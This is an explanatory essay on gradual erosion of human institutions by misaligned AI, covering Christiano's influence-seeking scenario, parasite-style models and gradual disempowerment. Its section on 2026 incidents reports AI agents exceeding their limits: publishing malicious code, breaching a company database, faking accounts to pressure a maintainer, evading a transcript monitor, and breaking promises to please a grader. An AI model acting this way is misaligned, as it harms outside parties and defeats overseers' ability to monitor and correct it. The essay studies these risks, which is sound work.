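# Gradual Erosion of Human Institutions by Misaligned AI as a Global Catastrophic Risk

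## What it means for AI to erode institutions

Some researchers think artificial intelligence could do lasting harm to humanity by gradually eroding human institutions. In this scenario, AI systems take on more and more of the work of governments, companies, courts and media, and over years or decades those bodies stop serving people, or people lose the means to correct them. The idea belongs to the study of global catastrophic risk, which also covers nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. The field also includes the better-known scenario of a sudden takeover, in which a very capable AI seizes control in one decisive episode rather than gradually.

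A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, acknowledges that the term has no single precise definition. In American law, however, the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title has defined it since December 2022 to cover events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

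An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), describes such a loss as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Besides extinction, Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a dystopia in which civilisation survives with little or nothing of value. If failing institutions caused an existential catastrophe, it would probably be a collapse or a dystopia, at least at first. The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction, which excludes a permanent worldwide dystopia.

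### Misaligned AI and misaligned institutions

An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles, such as a state, court, market or school, through which people act together. Suppose a benefits office buys software to decide claims, and the managers tell it to clear the backlog, keep the error rate down and reject any file with a document missing. The software clears the backlog, but it also rejects many people who qualify for help and have moved house, lost a payslip or misread the form. It has followed every instruction, yet the office no longer does what the public set it up to do. The office has become a misaligned institution, meaning that its results have drifted from what people want, whether or not any single AI in it disobeys.

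A misaligned AI pursues something other than what its developers, users or the public want. In the same office, that might be software that had learned to mark difficult claims as withdrawn, because withdrawals improved its score, and to keep this out of the managers' reports. The line between the two cases isn't perfectly sharp, because the public never wanted the obedient software's rejections either, and on a broad reading that software could be called misaligned too. But engineers can retrain the software that mislabels claims, while software that faithfully carries out bad rules will pass most of their inspections, so somebody has to change the rules.

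Offices drifted from their purpose long before they had computers, but people tended to correct them. A clerk bent a rule for a hard case, a complaint reached someone with authority, workers went on strike, or a newspaper ran a story. Replacing the clerks with software removes some of these corrections. An office can therefore erode while keeping its building, budget and name. It serves claimants less well, and they become less able to notice the failure and do something about it.

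### One decisive event, or a long slide

The argument for a sudden takeover is roughly that developers will build AI systems that pursue goals, and that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Systems with very different aims would therefore all have reason to acquire them. If such a system became far more capable than people, and its goals left no room for human welfare, it would take what it needed and people couldn't stop it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis. Institutions play little part in it, because they work more or less as usual until the takeover and no longer matter afterwards.

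In the gradual scenario, power shifts from people to AI in small, mostly lawful steps. A ministry automates its casework, a bank automates its lending, and a party has software draft its policies. Each step has a sensible reason, usually cost or speed. Together, the steps can leave people without control even if no AI seeks power, and there may be no identifiable moment when they lose it.

Ord's account of catastrophe seems to leave no room for gradual erosion. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", and says that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh objects that this overlooks another causal path, in which individually survivable harms build on one another until they cross a critical threshold. Ord's account also encourages researchers to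 treat existential and social harms from AI as separate, and to pay little attention to how a social harm might grow into an existential one.

The idea of a slow existential catastrophe dates back to at least 2002. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that Nick Bostrom's taxonomy of existential risks from that year included a "whimper" that might take a relatively long time to play out. Ord has elsewhere listed a slow slide into an AI-controlled future among the threats. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explainer on the vocabulary, raises the question of whether the catastrophe has to be a specific event, or even has to look catastrophic.

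The disagreement is partly about words. Any permanent loss has some last moment at which people could still have turned back, and Ord could call that moment decisive even if it seemed unremarkable at the time. But perhaps nobody would recognise it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and, because of advanced AI, can never fall. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else rationally goes on organising resistance for the rest of history. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that if people later learned the truth, their discovery would be evidence of a catastrophe but not a catastrophe itself. Her dictatorship arrives suddenly, but in a gradual erosion, too, people's hope of recovery would be weak evidence that recovery is still possible.

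One of the definitions that Greaves considers happens to suit the slow case well. It uses expected value, meaning the value of humanity's future averaged over the ways things might go, with each weighted by its objective chance. Call this E₁ at an earlier date and E₂ at a later one, and let Eₓ be the expected value if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. An existential catastrophe occurs between the two dates if

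E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − Eₓ)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent, though she thinks 50 would also be reasonable.

The formula doesn't require the two dates to be close together. If α is 90 percent, extinction counts as zero, and each year some avenue of recovery closes and takes a tenth of the remaining expected value with it, then no single year's loss comes near the threshold, but 22 consecutive years of such losses exceed it. A definition can therefore keep Ord's idea of lost potential without requiring a single event. The remaining dispute is factual and concerns whether such a decline could really happen and go uncorrected.

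### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

Much writing on AI risk moves quickly from machines gaining power to people losing it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) argues that this step needs separate justification, because "power" can mean two things. Power-to is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, while power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their good, so the coach doesn't disempower them. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone domination, and in that case one party's gain is automatically the other's loss.

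One person can gain power-to, the ability to achieve goals, without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and so gains power-to, and the patients who recover gain it too. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources help with almost any goal, which is a claim about power-to. Concluding directly from this that people will lose power confuses power-to with power-over.

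AI power may still lead to human loss, but any such claim has to specify the kind of loss. Besides domination, Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people can no longer get food and shelter, form social ties and build good lives, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can occur without the other. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say. A more familiar example for the study of institutions is a country where people live comfortably but cannot change anything by voting.

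AI systems that had gained power-to might bring these losses about by seeking control over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. Bales thinks this depends on the systems falling within a fairly narrow range, the "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need human labour or be vulnerable to human interference. Force must also gain the systems more than trade would, and it often doesn't. Nations frequently gain more from each other by trading than by fighting, and people under attack would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with rival systems.

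The other route is for AI systems to acquire the land, energy and money that people depend on, or to reshape the world in ways that suit people less. They could do this without controlling anyone, and even if humans posed no threat and had nothing to offer.

Bales closes with ten claims that bear on whether AI power would lead to radical human disempowerment:

- **Goals.** Some AI systems pursue goals; some of those goals are broad, reaching across long times and large scales; people lack the control needed to make the goals safe; and the goals reward seeking power.
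- **Position.** Goal-driven systems are much more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks; they outnumber people; and people voluntarily hand them substantial power.
- **Setting.** The Goldilocks zone exists; force works better than peaceful cooperation; and AI systems seek power in contexts where their gain is someone else's loss.

The conclusion doesn't require all ten of these, and even all ten together wouldn't guarantee it. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest of them speculative and leans towards scepticism about takeover, but doesn't settle the question.

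That verdict concerns AI systems that actively seize power, which is the case Bales set out to examine. Broad goals matter for a takeover because a system that only has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has no use for running civilisation. But Bales allows, in the paper's notes, that many systems with narrow goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to, much as a plague of locusts strips a field. If so, gradual erosion doesn't require broad goals, the Goldilocks zone or the superiority of force, which are some of the most contestable items on the list. It depends much more on the claim that people will hand over power voluntarily. It also requires a claim that isn't on the list, that people can't take the power back once they see how losing it has harmed them.

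The claims about capability have become easier to believe since Bales wrote. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the methods for aligning and monitoring it are still imperfect.

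### Feedback, resilience and thresholds

Whether many small handovers to AI stay small depends on how a society reacts to them. The terms for describing these reactions come from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another.

In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, when a city builds bike lanes, more people try cycling, and the new cyclists press for more lanes. In balancing feedback, a change leads to effects that counteract it. For example, good public transport takes cars off the road, but some passengers then start driving again because the roads are emptier. Both examples appear in the 2020 Human Development Report.

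Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and go on working. A family with three months' savings can pay for a broken boiler without missing the rent, which a family with no savings may be unable to do. A threshold is a level of pressure beyond which a system moves to a different state and may not return when the pressure lifts. Once the landlord has evicted the family and let the flat to someone else, the family can't get it back with next month's wages.

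According to the United Nations essay, a uniform and tightly connected network may cope well with minor disturbances and still be more prone to collapse as a whole. For example, if all of a country's benefits offices ran the same software, they might handle busy days better than clerks did, which could hide the risk that a single serious fault could stop every payment at once.

Writers on AI risk have put these parts together in three main ways. In models of parasitism, an AI gains influence by living off institutions that it weakens. Under gradual disempowerment, institutions stop needing people's work and support, and so stop answering to them. In the accumulative account, many smaller harms wear down resilience until a shock sets off a collapse. The case for worry rests on three assumptions, each of which could be false: that an economy growing through AI will push people out instead of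 benefiting them, that people will lose control of institutions that no longer need them, and that reinforcing feedback loops will outpace balancing ones.

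## An AI that lives off the institutions it weakens

In the parasitic version of the argument, the AI systems themselves are at fault. They gain influence by doing useful work for governments and companies, and later use it in ways that weaken those institutions. An early and much-discussed statement of this argument is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He thought that an AI catastrophe would probably not be a sudden takeover, and tried to describe a more realistic one.

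### From measurable goals to systems that seek influence

Christiano's story begins with trial and error, which works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little use to Bob if he wants to know whether Alice would help create the kind of society he hopes for, because nobody can check the answer quickly. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it helps the campaign much more than it helps Bob.

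Institutions rely on stand-ins for what people want, such as profit, reported crime or the number of complaints. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints. At first the system may do this by helping to prevent crime. Later, hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining may become easier ways to reduce them. Christiano expects a similar change in companies and legislatures. Companies would come to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and legislatures would come to pass laws that only appeared to help. He also expects that when investors tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would persuade them that they had succeeded when they had not.

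People would notice some of this and fix the measures. Over time, though, Christiano expects the fixes to become too complicated for humans to reason about, so people would hand the work to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. A country that slowed this process would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a point when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while and partly because the trend would look like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying.

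The second half of the essay adds an AI that seeks power, which nothing so far has required. Training a modern AI system means searching through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeping whatever scores well. If the search finds a system that seeks influence and understands its situation, that system will score well too, because it needs a good score to be used. Developers who look only at the scores can't tell it from a system that simply does its job.

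Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They might be common, because influence helps with a very wide range of goals, while the goal that developers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it may settle on roughly the right behaviour while the system is still too simple to score better by seeking influence. This is less reassuring if the system still understands the goal imperfectly when it becomes sophisticated, because a little more influence-seeking could then raise its score as much as a little more understanding would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

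Once such systems existed, they would be difficult to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares inspectors and monitors to an immune system, and they work only while they have some advantage in knowledge over the systems they check. If AI systems outthink human inspectors, people will have to automate the inspections, and the automated inspectors will be produced by the same kind of training.

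Meanwhile, society comes to depend on the systems. Early on, an influence-seeker makes itself useful and looks harmless, for example by earning money for its owners or giving sensible policy advice so that officials consult it more. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Now and then something goes badly wrong, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. But if people deal well with the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into adopting a real solution.

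Eventually, society reaches a point where it couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together. An influence-seeker then has more to gain from its position after a collapse than from continued good behaviour, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures. Humans might also lose control without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order that isn't carried out, then find that every means of restoring their authority depends on the same automated systems.

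The decline is slow, but the ending may be abrupt. One commenter on the essay complained that its wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies, when any effective army would by then be automated and could take control by force. That seems right, and it means Christiano's scenario differs from a sudden takeover mainly in that institutions voluntarily give the AI systems their position.

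Christiano presents this as a story, without a formal model or data. The first half assumes only that targets imperfectly capture what people want, a familiar problem, and that AI makes this worse. The second half depends heavily on how common influence-seeking systems turn out to be. It also doesn't explain why a system that benefits from its place in an institution would let that institution decay.

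### How much harm pays

Biologists have a standard way of thinking about the same puzzle in disease. A parasite that exploits its host harder may produce more offspring and spread faster, but a host that dies stops spreading it. The usual formula for this trade-off is

R₀ = b(a) / (m + a)

Here R₀ is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when no others have the parasite. If R₀ is below 1, the parasite dies out. The harm to the host, a, is measured as the extra rate at which infected hosts die. Transmission, b(a), rises with that harm, and m is the rate at which the parasite loses hosts for other reasons, such as recovery.

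For example, suppose b is the square root of a, and m is 0.1. A parasite that does very little harm, with a at 0.01, has an R₀ of about 0.91 and dies out. R₀ peaks at about 1.58 when a is 0.1, and falls to about 1.26 when a is 0.4. Natural selection would therefore favour a parasite that does moderate harm.

Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI system, but the comparison helps show what the parasite story assumes. If the hosts are government offices and the parasite is software that spreads when one office copies another, then harming an office has to help the software spread, or at least stay in use. That might happen if an office dismissed its caseworkers and then could not manage without the software. If harm brought no such advantage, the most successful software would be harmless, and the analogy would point to mutualism.

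The formula also shows the value of being able to leave. With a square root for transmission, the highest possible R₀ is 1/(2√m), which falls to 1 when m reaches 0.25. If offices drop the software for other reasons faster than that, it can't spread at any level of harm. An institution that can still cancel a contract or go back to working by hand therefore has a defence even when it can't tell good software from bad.

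Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Ideologies, rumours and customs have always needed living people to carry them, so those that killed their carriers or stopped them having children tended to limit their own spread. AI systems can now produce cultural material, pass it on and act on it. If they become the main carriers of culture, an ideology or custom could spread widely while the people around it do badly.

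In the formula, this reduces or removes the a in the denominator, which is the parasite's penalty for harming its host. The table keeps the same illustrative numbers and changes only that penalty.

| Harm to the host (a) | R₀ with the full penalty | R₀ with a quarter of the penalty | R₀ with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 2.53 | 3.16 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
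| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.92 | 9.49 |

If the penalty is cut to a quarter of its original size, the level of harm at which the AI spreads most rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and if there is no penalty, the AI always spreads more by doing more harm.

The old limit was loose, since tobacco smoking spread around the world even though it killed many smokers, mostly after they had passed on the habit. AI carriers also still need people, because human workers and customers largely provide their electricity, chips and money. How long that lasts depends on how far AI displaces people from the economy and the state.

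Small examples of culture that spreads partly through AI may already exist. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected online posts by people whose chatbots, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on similar mystical personas. Some of these people posted prompts, known as seeds, that were meant to bring out the same kind of persona in other people's chatbots. The posts are good evidence that people shared such prompts, but much weaker evidence that the personas were driving the process. Users may have been copying one another, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will go along with a mystical conversation. Lopez also had to rely on people who chose to post, so the collection doesn't show how common the pattern was. The personas were also vulnerable because they depended on a model that its developer could change or withdraw.

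### Two mathematical models of parasitic AI

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) try to make the parasite idea precise by modelling a person, a chatbot and the person's surroundings as three players in a repeated game. The person can investigate the surroundings directly, which takes effort, or ask the chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. The chatbot learns about the surroundings only from what the person types. The model is motivated by a scenario in which the person asks more and more questions, gets worse at finding things out alone, and so has to ask still more.

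The mathematics is simpler than the story. Each player has two possible states. The person knows the task well or badly, the chatbot is strong or weak, and the surroundings are complex or simple. Equations turn the current states into probabilities for the next ones, and the simulated person learns by trial and error which prompts bring the best rewards. Hu-Bolz and Stovold then track three quantities:

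- **Entropy** measures how uncertain a player's state is.
- **Mutual information** measures how much one player's state reveals about another's.
- **Transfer entropy** measures how far one player's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what the second player's own past already predicts.

For the parasitic case, Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the chatbot's influence on the person close to zero and made the chatbot's state depend strongly on its own past. Over 50 runs, the mutual information between the two peaked early and then dropped. The chatbot became more predictable, while the person didn't. Transfer entropy was high from the person to the chatbot and very low in the other direction. They interpret this as a machine that pays attention to the person just long enough to learn what it needs.

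The result doesn't fully support that reading. The one-way flow follows quite directly from the chosen settings, and it needn't be harmful. A weather station, for example, takes in a great deal from the weather and gives nothing back, but it isn't a parasite. The harm would be the person's loss of skill, which is part of the story but doesn't appear in this set of runs. The researchers also say they haven't yet calibrated the model with real-world data and plan user studies to do so.

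The second model in *Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026) covers a whole population. It is a mean-field game, in which each of a very large number of agents responds to the average behaviour of others, with added weights that let some groups influence one another more than others do. The four groups are expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. In the model, the same amount of investigating the world is between two and three times as hard for someone who knows nothing as for someone who knows everything. People can therefore become trapped in ignorance, because they learn too little to make learning easier.

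In the parasitic setting, the casual users start at about 0.07 on a knowledge scale from 0 to 1 and finish at about 0.85. They make a great effort early on, but it falls to nothing about seven-tenths of the way through the simulation. They end up bunched in a few nearly identical states, without the normal spread of a group of individuals. Their change of state comes mostly from the machines' pull, so anyone who looked only at effort and knowledge would wrongly think that they had learned well.

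To measure that pull, the researchers removed the links between people and machines, solved the model again and compared the results. People influenced the machines more than the reverse in every scenario, and the gap grew under parasitism. In the model, the same settings could also lead to different outcomes depending on where people started. Slightly noisier information could move many casual users who began with little knowledge into the machine-dependent state.

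The model has two important limits. The first is that Hu-Bolz and Stovold produced the parasitism by choosing the settings. They strengthened the machines' influence on casual users, weakened what those users learned from experts, and made one group of machines extractive from the start. They leave open whether extraction could arise without being built in. The second limit is that the model's rule for updating beliefs always moves people who make an effort closer to the truth. Average uncertainty falls further in the parasitic setting, to the equivalent of about 22 equally likely possibilities out of 50, against 29 in the mutualistic one. Hu-Bolz and Stovold warn that casual users in the parasitic setting are merely learning what the machines dictate, but under this rule those users' beliefs become more accurate. The harm is their dependence on the machines, which would show only if the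 machines failed or turned against them.

Still, the model is useful for showing that good results and busy people can conceal dependence. A benefits office with a short backlog and a low error rate might be hiding dependence in this way. But neither model includes offices, budgets, courts or rival suppliers, and neither uses data from a real institution. They show that a parasitic relationship is mathematically coherent, but they are far from showing that one is likely.

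### Would a stronger party prefer to cooperate?

One hopeful reply, also drawn from biology, is that powerful parties with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference when they share a world. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily among the monkeys. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart. Rival companies, and even rival gangs, generally find it cheaper to look for new markets than to destroy each other. People have no dealings with most species. On this view, misaligned AI would probably also cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

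One objection to this argument is that AI may be far more capable than people. Proponents reply that greater ability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with a rival, as well as to destroy one. People might gladly pay ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job and agree a price. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so they should find many more trades than people and ants do. Proponents conclude that, without evidence that ability favours conflict over its alternatives, we should expect the historical pattern to continue.

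However, I doubt the historical pattern would hold under a large gap in ability, because each kind of peace depends on something that the gap could remove.

People protect bees because replacing their pollination would be expensive. An AI system that could easily do for itself whatever people do for it would have less reason to protect them. Avoidance works when both sides would lose heavily in a fight, as rival gangs of similar strength would, but the stronger side risks less as its advantage grows. Avoidance also works best when the parties can stay apart, and a ministry can't stay apart from the software that runs it. Indifference would protect people least, since people were indifferent to many of the rainforest species they wiped out.

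The historical count is also less reassuring than it looks, because much of it is plankton and deep-sea fish, most of which never had anything people wanted. Species that occupied good farmland would make a fairer comparison. Greater ability makes every option easier, but the choice between options depends on which one becomes easier by the most, and nobody knows that for AI.

Even if the reply is right about extinction and subjugation, it may not address the risk to institutions. In the reply, domestication is a tolerable outcome because a pampered cat lives better than a wild one. In Bales's terms, domesticated people might avoid incapacitation but would be disenfranchised. Parasites, too, often leave their hosts alive for years. People and AI could therefore live in lasting peace even if institutions were no longer accountable to people.

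*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) takes the middle position that mutualism can last if institutions maintain it. In its simulations, people and AI systems supply each other's needs while a governance term restrains conflict and domination. With suitable governance, both sides do well and there is almost no domination. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, lock in a relationship with weak benefits, or stall AI development. Because the model builds in governance as a stabilising force, it can't show that real governments would supply the right amount. It also assumes that governance stays healthy, whereas in the parasite scenario AI weakens it.

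### How AI agents behaved in 2026

When Christiano wrote, there was little evidence about how capable AI agents behave when they are free to act. By late 2026 there was much more, a lot of it from security exercises that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems. In the exercises, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

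In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used information from one of the machines that installed it to enter a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

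Anthropic attributes the four incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could hurt someone. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to escape oversight. It searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe.

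In a July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). The institute knows of no resulting harm. Its earlier report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the security safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases.

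This incident comes closer to the erosion of an institution than the other four. Open-source software depends on strangers being able to propose changes and on maintainers judging those changes honestly. Fake supporters undermine that judgment. The maintainer's review withstood the pressure in this case, but a project that faced it every day might have to close itself to newcomers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also reports some coordination between agents. In one run, an agent left its account details where other agents on the same exercise could find them, and later added instructions for working together.

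In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated versions of the AISI exercise to test whether Mythos 5 realised its targets were people. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is more worrying than if it hadn't realised. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

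OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly attributes an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It is not clear that the problem is fading. Two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs in Anthropic's simulated exercise, against 82 percent for Mythos 5. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model behaved this way more often than its predecessors.

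### Recklessness and patience

Reckless pursuit of a task is different from the patient accumulation of influence that Christiano describes. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the models spent that time trying to finish an exercise. A patient influence-seeker would do useful work for years and avoid anything that might get it withdrawn. Breaking into companies during a safety test is likely to reduce trust in a model, so the incidents are, if anything, mild evidence that these models weren't patient influence-seekers. They can't rule out patient influence-seeking in models that behaved well, because a patient influence-seeker would also behave well.

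The incidents support Christiano's worry about automated inspectors. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reads transcripts after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about half. But the filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth, and new monitors that can stop a run reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour.

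Anthropic's account also includes a small, real example of selection for usefulness. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other skipped those exercises and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin within normal variation, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The choice fits Christiano's account of easy and hard measurements, because customers and staff notice usability every day, while a small loss of alignment is hard to detect. Anthropic did find the mistake within months and expand the exercises, but Christiano expects this kind of correction to become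 harder.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what training selects for. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically, so training has nothing to penalise, as Christiano argued about influence-seekers.

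To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

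The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a product that people use, and the upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The method also doesn't show why a model cares about its grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as future influence. Only the second is a parasite in Christiano's sense, but the two look the same in their measurements. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in practice increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and tests, and that this drive could still lead to human disempowerment, though it calls its analysis speculative.

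Reward-seeking therefore gives more support to the first half of Christiano's essay than to the second. Claimants would lose money if the benefits software mislabelled difficult claims to improve its score, even if it had no plans for the office's future. Managers who discovered the mislabelling could change how the software was scored, as long as the office still employed someone who could assess a claim from its file.

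## Institutions that stop needing people

If nobody at the office can do that, claimants may be in trouble even when the software has no aims of its own. This is the worry behind gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors made the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented it to a large machine-learning conference that July in *Position*, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced it to a general audience in October 2026.

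The central idea is that governments, markets and cultures have served people tolerably well because none of them could run without people. If AI removes their need for people, they will still have incentives to grow but much less incentive to look after anyone.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
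2. People keep the systems that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems came to depend less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
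5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment kept growing, especially in several systems at once, people would probably end up disempowered. In the extreme they couldn't even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, cites larger populations, greater wealth and longer lives as evidence that institutions serve people fairly well today, despite wars and pollution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks that institutions often do a terrible job, and that people get by because modern economies produce such a large surplus.

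We can also easily observe that economies, states and cultures affect one another. The claim that these institutions serve people because they depend on them is empirical too, but it is much harder to test, since nobody has seen a modern economy that could run without human work.

The rest of the argument is inference. The prediction of drift assumes that institutions stay in line now largely because they need people. It would fail if elections and courts were enough to keep them in line. The idea that AI will pursue bad rewards harder extends Christiano's point about measurable targets. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, because people who lose influence might still live well. The 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that some kinds of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a happy society.

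Kulveit and colleagues argue, separately from the six claims, that AI will replace people in the roles that matter. They reason that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, notes that gradual scenarios share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Mowshowitz would add a seventh claim, that owners will increasingly set up AI systems to act on their own because supervising them closely is slow. Without this claim, a reader could assume that whoever owns an AI system also controls it.

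### Acting on institutions and being needed by them

People influence an institution deliberately when they vote, complain, sue, switch to another shop or go on strike. They also influence it without trying, because it needs their work, taxes and military service. If the council of a factory town let the water become undrinkable, workers would leave and the council would lose the taxes that pay its salaries, whatever the councillors felt about the residents. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

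People's deliberate influence over institutions is hard to separate from the influence they have because institutions need them. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. A boycott requires customers with money, and most people get their money by working. An election changes a government only if officials and soldiers act on the result, and at present they are people who can refuse to serve a leader who ignores it. If AI replaced people in these roles, they could keep all their formal rights but achieve less and less by using them.

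Writers disagree about which kind of need matters most. The lay summary of *Position* stresses tax and predicts that states living mainly on AI profits will have little incentive to represent their citizens. Mowshowitz doubts that tax is so important and puts more weight on people's ability to withhold their work or rebel. Dictators, too, have had to keep people alive and able to produce and fight.

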